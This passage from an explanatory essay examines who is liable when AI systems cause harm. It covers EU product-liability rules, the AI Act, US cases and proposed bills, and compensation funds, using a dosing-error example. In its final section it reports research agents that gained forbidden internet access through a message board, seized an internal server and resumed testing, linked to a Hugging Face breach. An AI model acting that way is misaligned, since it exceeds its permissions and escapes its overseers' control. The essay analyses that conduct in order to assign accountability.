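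Suppose the patient who took ten times her dose sues the manufacturer of the finished assistant. That could be the vendor, if it sold a complete product, or the clinic, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. She doesn't have to identify the faulty part in this claim. If the assistant turned 0.5 mg into 5 mg, it was unsafe whether the error came from the fine-tune, the prompt or both.

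She can also sue the maker of a component, such as the base model, but then the cause inside the system matters, because she must show that the component was defective and made the whole product defective. The base model's provider can defend itself by proving that the fault came from the design of another company's product that contains the model. If the error occurred only because the outdated protocol was combined with the instruction to avoid decimals, she may have no claim against any component maker, only against the manufacturer of the whole assistant.

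The protocol's publisher is in a stronger position because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice took the same approach under the old directive in 2021, in a case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A software supplier might argue that a discharge page is also only information, but courts have not yet settled how much protection that argument gives when a defective program wrote the page.

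A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into use, becomes a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect concerns a part that the modification didn't affect. A garage that replaced a car's seats could argue this about faulty brakes. A vendor that fine-tuned a model would find this harder to prove, because training can change weights throughout the model. Its best evidence might be runs in which the base model alone makes the same error.

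### Getting evidence and presuming a cause

The directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once the patient has made a plausible claim. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.

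The court also presumes causation if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient can succeed by showing that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule applies only to the defendant, so a patient who sues only the clinic can't use it to get records from the base model's provider. The rule also can't help if nobody kept the relevant logs. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for the result.

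Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It would therefore help neither Hugging Face nor the financial firm's defrauded clients. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

The AI Act has separate rules on who must meet its safety duties when a system is changed. A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then normally supply information and technical access. Commission guidelines suggest that a company modifying a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A vendor training on a few thousand discharge letters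 would use far less than that. It could therefore be a manufacturer in a patient's lawsuit without being the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act.

### Developers and deployers in American law

American courts have mostly applied older rules. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes a common principle for their decisions. He divides an AI system into layers of human choices, from the goal developers set for training to supervision after release. Each party's responsibility would depend on what it decided at its layer, how specifically it intended the result and what harm it could foresee.

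*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested how far legal responsibility extends upstream. A mother sued a chatbot company and Google over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 the judge let claims against Google proceed, partly because Google had allegedly helped integrate its models into the chatbot and could therefore be liable as a component maker. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided how much either company had contributed.

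The alleged help with integration mattered because American law normally protects the supplier of a sound component from liability for what others build with it. That protection weakens if the supplier takes a substantial part in the integration and the integration makes the product defective. A provider whose engineers helped write the clinic's prompts could therefore face more liability than one that only sold access to its model.

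In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant accused a supplier of hiring software of discrimination. A judge ruled in 2024 that he could argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent when its software screened applicants. The ruling only let the claim continue, and Workday was the supplier, although Hilbert describes the case as holding a company that deployed AI liable. Workday's role matters because when an employer delegates a decision to a vendor's software, the vendor may also face a claim.

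The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would divide liability more clearly between developers and deployers. It would make developers liable for defective design and inadequate warnings, among other things, and would treat a deployer like a developer if the deployer substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill has not become law, and it would still leave courts to decide the hard case in which a sound model and an ordinary modification are harmful only together.

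### Who pays when the cause can't be divided

Replay can show that two components caused a harm together without showing how to divide liability for it. In the earlier example, the fine-tune and the outdated protocol raised the error rate by 39 points, and the Shapley method assigned 19 points to the fine-tune and 20 to the protocol. Suppose the patient's losses come to $390,000. If a court made each company pay only its Shapley share, the vendor would owe $190,000 and the clinic $200,000. If the vendor were bankrupt, the patient would lose almost half her compensation.

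Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $390,000 from the clinic, which could then try to recover the vendor's share. The Product Liability Directive uses this rule when several businesses are liable for the same damage. The best argument for it is that the patient did nothing wrong and knows the least about the system, whereas the companies chose to work together and can settle their shares by contract. Both companies also contributed to the harm, since removing either component would have prevented most of the errors.

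The main objection is that a rich company may pay for a poorer one's mistakes. A base model's provider could face such claims from thousands of products, and might respond by refusing medical customers or by making small clinics promise to cover its losses. Hilbert suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American law on polluted land. Courts applying it can hold one polluter liable for the whole cleanup unless that polluter proves that the harm is divisible and that its own share is smaller. But a company can't use that defense when the harm required both companies' contributions.

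A rebuttable presumption moves the burden of proof to the company. In Hilbert's version, if an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, its supplier must show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This is attractive because suppliers can get evidence that patients can't. Suppliers would also have a reason to keep logs and old models, since these might clear them.

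A presumption can be wrong, however, and an innocent company may be unable to disprove it. In the first section's example, a new fine-tune raised the error rate from 1 to 3 pages in 1,000, so the chance that it caused a particular error was at least two-thirds. A court might well call that likely, but up to a third of the patients who won could have received a wrong dose from the old version too. If the rate had risen from 2 to 3, the minimum chance would be one-third, and the rates alone would no longer show that causation was likely. The vendor could not use a replay to defend itself if its host had deleted the model.

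Compensation funds avoid most of this dispute. Hilbert's examples include the American vaccine programme, funded by a tax on each dose, and insurance that nuclear operators pay for jointly. He reports that about 60% of the vaccine programme's awards are settlements, in which the government doesn't decide whether the vaccine caused the injury. A fund suits cases where the records have disappeared or several suppliers contributed to the harm, because an injured person can get money without waiting years to find out who was responsible.

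But a fund can reduce the pressure to find and fix the fault. Suppose AI assistants write 100 million discharge pages a year and seriously injure one patient per million pages, with average losses of $390,000. A levy of 39 cents a page would cover the claims. A vendor that halved its error rate would still pay 39 cents a page. The fund could charge safer vendors less, but doing that fairly would require knowing whose component caused which injuries. The fund would also need rules on which injuries qualify, and AI systems cause a much wider range of harms than vaccines do.

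Hilbert sees funds as an addition to lawsuits, not a replacement. For example, a fund could pay the patient first and then sue any company that the evidence later implicated. The fund would have more money and expertise than the patient for a long investigation, and it could look for patterns across many claims.

### Decisions behind the model's behaviour

Even a correct technical finding can direct attention away from the people responsible, as Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue about the Hugging Face breach in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They regard an AI system's outputs as the result of human decisions and object to language that presents the agents as independent actors. They warn that starting an investigation with why the model misbehaved may help the company present ordinary management failures as a new and unforeseeable technical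 problem.

They would start with OpenAI's decisions over the 64 days from 26 May to 29 July:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server, made repairs and resumed testing |
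| 20–29 July | After linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI shut down the research models in stages |

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. It accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. METR's seven questions didn't cover these failures, so its report could not assess them, however accurate it was. Nguyen and colleagues are right that the choice of questions can favour a company, especially when the company helps to choose them.

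Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is one version of the "rogue agent" defence. The defendant can still dispute whether its own conduct caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable.

Technical findings help with that dispute. A list of bad decisions doesn't show which ones made a difference, but the counterfactual test applies to decisions as well as components. METR found that the message board used in the attack began on 8 July, the day after testing resumed. If OpenAI had stopped the June test but still restarted in July, the attack might have happened anyway. Keeping the tests suspended would have prevented it. OpenAI also reports that the research agents had trained during a period when an earlier message board was available. If that training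 taught them to look for other boards, the failure to act in May mattered as well. To test this, OpenAI would have to compare the model with a version trained without the earlier board.

Technical evidence can also correct accounts of who knew what, and when. Nguyen and colleagues mention 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in their entry for the 27 June alert, but METR counted those on the later board, between 8 and 13 July. Staff could not have seen those messages in June. They may still have been wrong to let the test continue, but that decision should be judged on the evidence staff had at the time.

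The clinic's investigator would face the same task on a smaller scale. If replay shows that the wrong dose appears only when the instruction to avoid decimals and the outdated protocol are both present, she should find out who approved the instruction, who was supposed to remove the protocol, and whether either had seen an earlier error.
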